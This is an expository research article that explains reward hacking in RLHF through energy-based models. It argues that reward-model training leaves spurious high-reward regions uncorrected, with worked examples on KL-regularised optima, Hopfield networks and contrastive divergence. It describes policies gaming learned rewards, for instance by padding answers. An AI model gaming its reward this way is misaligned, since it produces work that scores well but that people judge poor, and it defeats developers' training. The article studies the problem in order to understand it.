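# Spurious low-energy regions in reward models as an explanation of reward hacking

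## Energy functions, reward models and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a machine-learning system's score while the quality of its work stalls or falls. It is a persistent problem in large language models because developers train them partly to score well on a reward model, a second neural network that takes a response and outputs a single number intended to represent how much people would like it. The reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, so training hard against it can produce responses that score well but that people dislike.

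An energy-based model assigns every possible output a number, called its energy, and makes low-energy outputs common and high-energy outputs rare. Training can mistakenly leave low energy on outputs that look nothing like the data. Negating a reward model's score also gives an energy function, so the same fault might explain some reward hacking.

### Energy and probability

An energy-based model (EBM) turns energies into probabilities with the formula

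p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where E(x) is the energy of output x. The constant Z, called the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A temperature T enters by replacing E with E/T. The table works this out for a world with only four states.

| State | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
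|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 57.4% | 78.7% | 43.6% |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 21.1% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| C | 5 | 0.007 | 0.4% | 0.004% | 3.6% |
| D | 1 | 0.368 | 21.1% | 10.7% | 26.4% |

At T = 1, the partition function Z is 1 + 0.368 + 0.007 + 0.368, or about 1.74. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on A, the state with the lowest energy, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. The probabilities depend only on differences in energy. Adding 3 to all four energies reduces every exp(−E) and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

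Z is easy to compute for four states. For responses of 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10^470 terms, too many to add up directly. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes this as a tradeoff. Because the energies don't have to add up to a fixed total, a designer can use almost any neural network as the energy function, but then has no direct way to compute exact probabilities or draw samples.

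### Sampling by local moves

The usual way to avoid computing Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which needs only the energy differences between states. In its simplest form, the Metropolis algorithm, the sampler proposes a small random change to its current state. If the change lowers the energy, the sampler accepts it. If the change raises the energy by Δ, the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−Δ) and otherwise keeps its current state. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each state in proportion to its true probability.

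A sampler may need to run for a very long time to reach a low-energy state behind a high barrier, so one with a limited budget can miss it. If the four states are in a row, A–B–C–D, and the sampler proposes a step left or right with equal chance, a chain that starts at A gets to B easily. To reach D it has to pass through C, and it accepts the step from B up to C only 1.8% of the time. The trip from A to D takes about 820 steps on average. If the chain stops after 100 steps, it will have missed D in nearly nine runs in ten, although D should receive 21% of the samples. Raising the energy of C from 5 to 10 hardly changes the probability of D, but it lengthens the average trip to about 120,000 steps.

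For continuous outputs such as images, the common choice is Langevin dynamics, which replaces blind proposals with the slope of the energy:

x_new = x − η ∇E(x) + √(2η) · noise

The ∇E term moves x toward lower energy, the random noise occasionally lets it escape shallow minima, and η sets the step size. Song and Kingma state that, under some regularity conditions, the distribution of the samples converges to the model's distribution as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. Practitioners stop after far fewer steps, so they are using a short-run sampler.

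Langevin dynamics needs a gradient with respect to the output, so it can't be applied directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that Metropolis-type samplers still work on discrete text because they only have to evaluate energies. However, an ordinary language model doesn't run a sampling chain; it writes a response token by token, from left to right. Any parallel with slow sampling therefore has to concern how developers train the model rather than how it produces a single answer.

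### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard recipe for training a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a model that already writes passable answers, the reference policy, written π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model choosing its text.) Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model r(x, y) so that its scores predict these choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

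P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

If y₁ scores 1 point higher than the other response, the model predicts that annotators choose y₁ 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95%. As with energies, only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predictions. Fitting pushes up the score of each chosen response and pushes down the score of each rejected one, so the rejected responses play the same role as negative samples in training an EBM. The loss has no term for a response that nobody compared with another, so that response's score depends on how the network generalises.

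Then the reinforcement learning starts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lays out the loop: the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for it, training maximises

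average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and over responses y from the policy π. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. This objective has an exact optimum, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), which is itself an energy-based model with β as its temperature.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, so its unit is the nat. If training only ruled out responses holding half of the reference policy's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At 10 nats, the policy's typical response is roughly 22,000 times as likely as it was before training.

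Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Dai and Du cite a bound of ln N − (N−1)/N on the resulting divergence, with equality when rewards are continuous. Picking the best of 100 responses gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats, and reaching 10 nats would require picking the best of about 60,000.

### Reward hacking

The textbook example of reward hacking involves answer length. Annotators often prefer the fuller of two answers, with good reason, because it tends to contain more of what they asked for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the example that a reward model may learn that length is a useful predictor of preference. During reinforcement learning, the policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers, which gives readers the same content in more words. *Reinforcement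 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers among the outputs that score well but that people judge poorly.

Reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation, occurs when optimisation raises the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a measure of true quality, but human judgements are expensive to collect at every step of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense with a synthetic set-up, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes and builds on. A large "gold" reward model labels the comparisons in place of human annotators, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The experimenters can then plot both scores against the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, a measure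 of how much optimisation has taken place. The proxy score almost always rises, but past some point the gold score can fall. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

A reward model that predicts human choices well can still become a bad target for optimisation. Most accounts of why this happens start with a change in the responses the model has to judge. Its training comparisons come from one distribution of responses, and the policy produces another as it improves. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing the policy into parts of the output space that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the score stops tracking quality. High accuracy on held-out comparisons offers little protection, since those also come from the original distribution.

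*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes two problems that are easily confused. A reward model may give high scores to poor responses because they lie outside its training data, or it may have learned a spurious correlation that makes it reward unintended behaviour. The length example seems to belong mostly to the second problem, because the annotators' comparisons already favour long answers. An account based on uncorrected regions addresses the first.

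### Spurious memories in Hopfield networks

Researchers have long known that low-energy states can arise without anyone putting them there. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, studied a network of on–off neurons that acts as a memory. Each neuron switches on or off according to the weighted sum of its inputs. When the connections are symmetric, every switch lowers an energy function or leaves it unchanged, so the network settles into a local minimum, a state with no lower-energy neighbors. Storing a pattern means adjusting the connections so that the pattern is at a local minimum. The network can then recover a whole memory from a fragment, because the fragment starts it in a state that leads to that minimum.

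Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 neurons and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or in a stored pattern with every neuron flipped. The flipped versions are also stable because the update rule is symmetric. Another 5% ended very close to a stored pattern, and the remaining 10% settled in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

A year later, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, explained where one class of these states comes from. In their example, a network stores three memories, "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and also acquires a fourth, "Walter, grey", that it was never taught. The two Walter memories reinforce each other on the name and cancel on the colour, so the colour comes from the third memory. Putting the patterns from the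 16-neuron version they printed into their energy formula gives −208 for each of the three real memories and −144 for the mixture, compared with an average of 0 for random patterns. The spurious state has higher energy than the real memories, in line with their mathematical analysis, but it is still a local minimum, so a network that starts nearby will end up in it.

Their remedy was to start the network from a random state, let it settle into a valley, and then apply the learning rule in reverse, at a small fraction of its normal strength, to whatever state it had reached. In a network of 32 neurons with the strength set at 0.01, storing a memory lowers that memory's energy by 992, and one unlearning step raises the energy of the settled state by about 10. The energy of an unrelated state does not change on average. Repeating this process made the five stored memories more evenly accessible.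 At first the easiest was about three times as easy to reach as the hardest, and afterwards it was only 1.4 times as easy. The share of runs that ended in spurious states also fell.

Unlearning weakens states without checking whether they are real or spurious. It works because spurious valleys are more sensitive to it than real memories are, but Hopfield and colleagues warn that too much unlearning eventually destroys the real memories too. They also tried simpler changes, such as clipping the connection strengths, and got no comparable benefit. They attribute this to a lack of feedback, since the simpler changes don't use information about which states the network actually falls into.

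Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, finds that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also have spurious states. As the training set grows, these models go from storing their examples to generalising. Spurious states, which are stable low-energy patterns absent from the data, appear during this transition and become rare again as the training set grows further.

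In RLHF, unlearning would mean training a policy, collecting the bad responses it drifts into, and retraining the reward model to score them lower. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on the hacking behaviours discovered during training did not prevent reward hacking. This could be because correcting one region leaves others uncorrected, or because the hacking has another cause.

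### The hypothesis

Several authors have stated parts of the comparison. Dai and Du come closest. They write the optimum of RLHF as an energy-based model, observe that a policy can exploit an inaccurate verifier, and mention, in a discussion of puzzle solving, that a sum of separately trained energies can have spurious minima. But they do not explain reward hacking by the ways energy-based model training fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes high scores for poor responses beyond the training data, but does not connect them to energy-based models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses "energy" in a different sense, to mean the summed absolute size of a network's internal activations. Searches of arXiv found no fuller statement, so the comparison as a whole is an inference from separate results.

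The hypothesis is that some reward hacking consists of the policy finding spurious regions that reward training never corrected. A spurious region is a set of responses that have high reward, and so low energy, but that people would judge to be bad. Preference training lowers the reward of responses that lose comparisons, so it can miss a region if no comparison included a response from it or one similar enough. The error does no harm while the reward model only ranks familiar answers. But reinforcement learning samples millions of responses and shifts probability toward those that score highest, so if it samples responses from the region, the policy learns to produce them. If the hypothesis is right, the reward model was wrong about the region before policy training began, and training it on new comparisons from the region should lower the reward there.

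## Why a KL-regularised policy is an energy-based model

For one prompt x, training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over every possible response y. Elementary calculus is enough to find the policy that maximises J.

### Deriving the optimum

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the steps. Treat the probability of each response as a separate variable. The probabilities have to add up to one, so add a term λ(1 − Σ π(y|x)) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

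r(x, y) − β (log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm and exponentiating both sides gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−(λ + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing it as 1/Z(x) gives the target distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

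The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. The derivation needs a positive β, a reward with an upper limit, and a policy that gives no probability to responses the reference policy can't produce. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) points out that the formula follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

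Suppose, for example, that a model can answer a request for a two-word café review in only four ways. The table uses invented probabilities and rewards, with β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | Total energy | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food | 60% | 1 | −0.49 | 63.5% |
| good value | 20% | 0 | 1.61 | 7.8% |
| great food | 19% | 0 | 1.66 | 7.4% |
| great value | 1% | 4 | 0.61 | 21.3% |

Here Z is about 2.57. The high reward of "great value" raises its probability from 1% to 21%, but "good food" is still three times as likely because its initial probability was much higher.

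### The two parts of the energy

Matching π* to the form exp(−E)/Z gives the total energy:

E(x, y) = −r(x, y)/β − log π_ref(y|x)

Dai and Du call this kind of model a residual EBM, meaning one that adds an energy to an existing base distribution. The reference term, −log π_ref, measures how surprising the response would have been before training. It is 0.5 nats for "good food" and 4.6 nats for "great value". The reward term lowers the energy by 1/β nats for each point of reward, so the 4 points for "great value" almost cancel its reference term.

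Z drops out of any comparison between two responses:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

At β = 1, a reward lead of 3 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 20, so the odds of "great value" against "good food" rise from 1:60 to 1:3.

An error in the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily cause an error of the same size in the policy. A bad response with a high reward has low reward energy, but its total energy can still be high if the reference policy would almost never write it. *SAGE* (2026), which studies training with rewards of 0 or 1, describes the same effect as a drawback because it also holds back good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. With such rewards, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.5 the limit is a factor of 7.4, so a correct solution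 with a reference probability of one in a billion stays extremely rare.

### Training as approximation of a fixed distribution

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging expresses the reward through the target distribution:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substitute this into J. The average reward becomes β times the average of log(π*/π_ref), plus β log Z, and the penalty subtracts β times the average of log(π/π_ref). The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

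J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses this relation to give a short proof that π* is optimal. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is largest when π = π*.

In the café example, β log Z is 0.94. The untrained reference policy has an average reward of 0.64 and no penalty, so its J is 0.64, and the shortfall of 0.30 equals its divergence from π*. A policy that always answers "great value" gets a reward of 4 but incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.61. Its J is therefore −0.61, which is lower than the reference policy's.

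The identity turns reward maximisation into variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is hard to sample from by adjusting one that is easy to sample from. The reference policy, the reward model and β fix the target distribution before reinforcement learning begins, and training only moves the policy toward it. If the target gives a fifth of its probability to a bad response, a perfectly optimised policy will produce that response a fifth of the time.

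KL(π ‖ π*) averages log(π/π*) over the policy's own responses. It is large if the policy often writes responses that are rare under the target, but responses the policy never writes don't enter the average. Researchers call this direction "reverse" KL and describe it as mode-seeking, because a policy that can't match the target exactly may settle on a few of the target's most probable regions and drop the rest. If the café model could give only one answer, the best choice would be "good food", with J = 0.49, and the model would never answer "great value". Mode-seeking can therefore make a policy miss a spurious region, or settle entirely inside one if that region holds most of the target's probability.

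The opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), penalises a policy for leaving out anything the target favours. It requires an average over the target distribution, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes sampling from that distribution as intractable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt. The paper classifies both GRPO and FlowRL as methods that minimise reverse KL, even though FlowRL learns the partition function.

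Training on samples from the reference policy, each weighted by exp(r/β), approximates the forward direction. Fan shows that this minimises KL(π* ‖ π), but the weights can be very uneven. In the café example, "great value" appears about once in 100 samples but accounts for roughly a fifth of the total weight.

### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

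Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O and sets the probability of "yes" for response y to exp(r(x, y)). This works only if no reward is above zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward can arrange that without changing π*. At β = 1, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = yes) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

which is the target distribution. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, for instance, then π* is what the reference policy would write given that the text is inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares the evidence, as if two independent judges had both approved the text. J also gets a statistical meaning, as a lower bound on log Z, the log probability of "yes" under the prior. The gap between the bound and log Z is KL(π ‖ π*).

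Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates two ways training can go wrong. The target may fail to express what people want, or the policy may fail to approximate the target. A spurious region is a failure of the first kind, because the reward model provides strong evidence for responses that don't deserve it, and a correct update makes those responses more likely. Applying the distinction to spurious regions is an inference, since Korbak and colleagues mention only that language models can exploit adversarial examples in reward models.

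The Bayesian reading shouldn't be taken too literally. Developers choose β, which sets how much evidence a point of reward provides, whereas an ordinary likelihood has no such setting. Fan therefore refers to a "pseudo-likelihood" and a generalised form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β and hasn't explained why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

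### From whole responses to single tokens

π* gives probabilities for whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts the two arrangements. An ordinary language model makes its probabilities add up to one at every token, while an EBM over sequences has a single unknown constant for the entire sequence.

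Dai and Du give the next-token probabilities that would reproduce π* exactly:

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) · ψ_t / ψ_(t−1)

Here y_<t is the text before token t, and ψ_t is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible completions of the response after token t. A token becomes more likely if it raises this average. Before any token, ψ₀ is Z(x). After the last one, nothing remains to complete, so ψ is exp(r/β) for the finished response. Multiplying the factors for all the tokens cancels every ψ in between and gives the formula for π* again.

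In the café example, the reference policy follows "good" with "food" 75% of the time, so ψ after "good" is 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 1, or 2.29. It follows "great" with "value" only 5% of the time, but ψ after "great" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 54.6, or 3.68. The target therefore raises the probability of "great" from 20% to 29%, although 95% of the reference policy's completions after "great" get no reward. It also raises the probability of "value" after "great" from 5% to 74%.

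Computing ψ exactly is as hard as computing Z, because both require summing over far too many responses. Estimating ψ from samples is unreliable when a few rare completions dominate the average. For example, ten sampled completions of "great" will not include "value" 60% of the time, and the estimate will then be 1 instead of 3.68.

Practical methods approximate ψ. Dai and Du treat value models and process reward models, which score unfinished answers, as such approximations. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's weights to bring its ordinary next-token probabilities closer to the right ones, so the model doesn't need to search when it answers.

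Lowering the temperature at each token doesn't have the same effect as lowering the energy of whole responses. In an example from Dai and Du, one possible first token leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses favours the token with one response, by 0.16 to 0.12, but squaring the probabilities of the tokens favours the token with three, by 0.36 to 0.16.

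### Results for an idealised model

Tan and Hong use the energy-based form to prove results about a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. They treat revision as a random walk between states, with T(g|f) as the probability of going from answer f to answer g. They assume that the reward for a revision is the difference h(g) − h(f) in some quality score h. They also assume that the reference model's moves between any two answers are balanced according to how common each answer is in the data. The walk then satisfies detailed balance, the condition that makes the Metropolis algorithm sample correctly:

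T(g|f) / T(f|g) = exp(V(f) − V(g))

V acts as an energy, and the walk's distribution never gets further, in KL divergence, from one proportional to exp(−V). (The V they print contains −h/β where their assumptions give −2h/β, but detailed balance holds either way.)

They also bound the time the walk takes to reach low-energy answers. If V falls by at least γ per step on average from every state outside the desired set, the expected time is at most (V(f) − m)/γ, where m is the lowest value of V. This condition rules out cases where a high barrier traps the walk in a poor local minimum. Their general convergence bound allows for barriers, but the rate it guarantees can be arbitrarily slow. These theorems are about an already trained model revising its answers, so they don't show that reinforcement learning reaches π*. And if h is a learned score, a low V doesn't necessarily mean the answer is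 good.

Tan and Hong's results on training are more relevant to reward hacking. They follow an idealised method, natural gradient ascent, which adjusts every response's probability directly using exact rewards. After training time t, the policy is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(λ_t r(x, y)), with λ_t = (1 − exp(−βt))/β

The multiplier λ_t grows from 0 toward 1/β, so an ideal run that stops early reaches the exact target distribution for a stronger penalty, 1/λ_t. Real training uses sampled responses, so it may not follow this path, especially where high rewards are rare.

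For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) depends only on the current and target accuracies, because the reward changes the total probability of correct answers but not their probabilities relative to one another. With a reference accuracy of 10% and β = 0.5, the target accuracy is 45%. When λ_t is halfway to its limit, accuracy is 23% and the remaining divergence is 0.12 nats.

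The same path could account for the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, although Tan and Hong don't make this connection. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then a multiplier of λ raises the average reward by λσ² and the KL divergence by λ²σ²/2. The gain in reward is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The pattern describes the learned reward, so it would appear whether or not true quality improved.

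### Where the identity stops holding

Without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so collapse onto a few answers isn't by itself a sign of reward hacking. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, and says the KL term only counteracts it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the KL penalty, which preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

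*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every response the reference policy can give keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak when β is small. At β = 0.1, "good food" would keep a probability of about six in a trillion.

The penalty also has to refer to a fixed policy. Some reinforcement learning methods instead penalise divergence from the policy's previous version. Dai and Du show that each update then multiplies the latest policy by another exponential of the reward, so the energy accumulates. After k updates with strength β, the policy is the same as after one update from the original policy with strength β/k. In the café example, "great value" reaches 21% after one update, 86% after two and 99% after three, whereas with a fixed reference it would stay at 21% however long training lasted. Penalising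 divergence from the previous version therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves from the original. Developers who periodically replace the reference with the latest policy would get the same accumulation.

PPO's clipping works similarly, removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion relative to the policy that generated the sample. That policy is a recent one, so clipping alone doesn't keep training near the original policy. Fan notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO optimise substitutes for J, and that the formula for π* doesn't imply that these methods reach π*.

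How the KL penalty is implemented can also change the objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of estimating the KL term by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient. Putting the same log ratio in the loss gave a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty had no systematic effect, and training became unstable at several values of β. Putting a lower-variance estimator in the reward caused training to collapse. Training was stable with that estimator in the loss, as in GRPO, but the gradient was biased.

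*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that this lower-variance estimator ends up penalising the divergence in the opposite direction from the intended one. For an answer of a single token, the penalty becomes KL(π_ref ‖ π), and repeating the derivation with it gives

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (c − r(x, y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. This is no longer an exponential reweighting. If each café review were a single token, "great value" would receive about 70% at β = 1 instead of 21%. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which in effect gives every prompt its own β.

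Even with the intended objective, training may not produce π*. Korbak and colleagues note that π* can lie outside the set of distributions a given model can express, and training may also stop before reaching the best one it can. The trained policy therefore approximates the energy-based model. Developers can measure J(π), but they don't know log Z, so they can't tell how far the policy is from its target. If a trained policy never writes some high-reward response, the target may give that response little probability, or training may not have found it.

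## How training leaves spurious low-energy regions uncorrected

Training an energy-based model lowers the energy of the training examples and raises the energy of everything else. Training with the standard objective, maximum likelihood, does the raising on samples drawn from the model itself. Drawing exact samples takes too much computation, so practical methods use substitutes, many of which stay close to the data.

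### The two halves of the gradient

Maximum likelihood looks for the parameters θ that make the training data most probable. This is the same as minimising the average of −log p(x) over the data. Since p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, the loss is

L(θ) = average over data of E(x) + log Z

The gradient of log Z with respect to θ is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(−E(x)) · (−∇E(x)) = −Σ p(x) ∇E(x)

The weights in the last sum are the model's own probabilities, so the sum is an average over samples from the model. The full gradient therefore has two halves:

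∇L = (average over data of ∇E(x)) − (average over model samples of ∇E(x))

Training moves θ against this gradient, so each step lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's current samples. When the model's distribution matches the data distribution, the two effects cancel.

The second half removes spurious regions. If a region without data holds 30% of the model's probability, 30% of the model's samples fall there, and each step pushes the region's energy up. The push weakens as the region loses probability. Hopfield's unlearning step had only this half and did not also lower the energy of the real memories.

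Dai and Du show that most ways of training an EBM keep this form and only replace the model samples with negative samples from a distribution, q, that takes less compute to sample. The gradient is then wrong wherever q differs from the model. If q never produces samples from a spurious region, training doesn't directly raise that region's energy.

### A spurious state that short chains miss

The best-known substitute is contrastive divergence (CD). It starts a Markov chain at each training example, runs it for a few steps (often only one), and uses the end points as negative samples. If the model already matched the data, the chains would on average stay where they started, so any drift away from the data reveals an error. But a short chain can only reveal errors near its starting point.

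Suppose five states in a row have energies 0, 0, 4, 4 and −2, and the data are split equally between the first two. The Metropolis algorithm draws the negative samples, proposing a step left or right with equal probability. If each energy is a separate parameter, training changes it in proportion to the state's share of the negative samples minus its share of the data.

| State | Energy | Share of data | Share of model | Share after one step from data | Push on energy, maximum likelihood | Push on energy, one-step CD |
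|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10.6% | 50% | −0.394 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 10.6% | 49.5% | −0.394 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | +0.002 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 78.4% | 0 | +0.784 | 0 |

The model gives state 5 more than three quarters of its probability, although no data point is there. A single maximum-likelihood update with step size 1 raises the state's energy from −2 to −1.22 and cuts its probability to 53%. One-step contrastive divergence doesn't change the energy of state 5, because a chain that starts at state 2 needs at least three moves to reach it. Running the chains longer helps, but slowly. About 1.1% of them are at state 5 after 10 steps and 14% after 100, and a chain takes about 660 steps on average to first reach it.

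The CD gradient is close to zero for every state, so a developer watching it would conclude that training had almost finished. The small remaining gradient makes the problem worse, because it raises the energy of state 3 and therefore the barrier in front of state 5.

In a neural network the energies share parameters, so raising the energy of state 3 could also raise or lower that of state 5. Generalisation can therefore correct a spurious low-energy region that the sampler never visits, or create one.

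### Where other negative samples come from

In persistent contrastive divergence, each chain continues from where it stopped at the previous update instead of restarting at the data, so its steps add up over training. In the five-state example, a chain that reaches state 5 has only a 0.12% probability of leaving at each step, so it would keep supplying negative samples from there until the energy had risen. The disadvantage, as Dai and Du note, is that the chains lag behind the model, which changes with every update.

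Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) avoids chains altogether. It trains a classifier to tell data from noise drawn from a fixed distribution p_n, with ν noise samples for each data point. The classifier's log odds that x is data are

−E(x) − c − log(ν p_n(x))

where the learned number c takes the place of log Z. Fitting the classifier therefore also fits the energy. The negative samples are data and noise points, each weighted by the probability the classifier gives it of being data, so low-energy noise points get the strongest push.

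With noise spread evenly over the five states, one noise sample per data point, and c at its correct value, NCE raises the energy of state 5 at a rate of 0.16. Ten noise samples per data point increase the rate to 0.56, closer to the exact rate of 0.78. The extra samples help because one in five lands on state 5, whereas random strings of tokens would almost never land on a particular kind of fluent but bad answer. Dai and Du also recommend noise that resembles the data, since a classifier learns little from noise that is easy to recognise. However, such noise is less likely to include samples from regions far from the data.

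A learned sampler is a second network trained to produce low-energy outputs, with a bonus for variety so that it doesn't settle on a single one. Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, attribute spurious modes in earlier EBMs partly to poor negative samples, because sampling chains that move in small steps rarely cross the low-probability regions between modes. Their generator produces each sample in one pass, without having to cross these regions. On three two-dimensional datasets, plots of the learned density showed no spurious modes. On a dataset of stacked digits with 10,000 combinations, the generator produced all 10,000, compared with 9,538 for a standard generative adversarial network.

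The digit test measures missing modes, not spurious ones, and nobody can find spurious modes by plotting the density in high dimensions. A learned sampler can also miss spurious regions because it minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. The policy in RLHF is also a learned sampler, but the standard recipe doesn't use its samples as negatives to train the reward model.

### Score matching and isolated regions

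Score matching fits the slope of the log probability with respect to x, called the score. The score equals −∇E(x), since Z doesn't depend on x and drops out. The loss is the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's score, called the Fisher divergence. Dai and Du show that this amounts to contrastive divergence with a single, vanishingly small Langevin step, so the negative samples hardly move away from the data.

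Score matching has a well-known weakness when the data form separate clusters. Suppose the true distribution is π p₁(x) + (1 − π) p₂(x), and the two components don't overlap. Inside the first component, the log probability is log π + log p₁(x). Because log π is constant, its slope is zero, so the score contains no information about π. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) calls score matching "completely blind" to how much probability each component should have. If regions of moderate probability connect the components, the slopes there determine the proportions, but a finite dataset may contain few or no points in those regions.

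*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) states that the Fisher divergence between two mixtures of the same components goes to zero as the components move apart, whatever the proportions in each mixture. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (2022) reports the same failure with neural networks. When two bell curves were far apart, the network learned their shapes almost perfectly and got only their proportions wrong.

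A spurious region is an extreme case in which a component's correct weight is zero. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model splits its probability equally between that curve and a copy ten units away. The Fisher divergence between the data and this model is about 0.00002. A model with a single curve shifted by 0.1 has a divergence of 0.01, more than 400 times as large. The KL divergence from the data to the model, which maximum likelihood minimises, is instead larger for the model with the spurious copy, at 0.69 nats compared with 0.005 for the shifted curve.

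The problem also occurs with discrete data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) mixed two Poisson distributions, which produce whole numbers, and found that when the two were well separated, a discrete version of the Fisher divergence stayed roughly constant as the mixing proportion changed. This result doesn't apply directly to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss compares scores rather than slopes.

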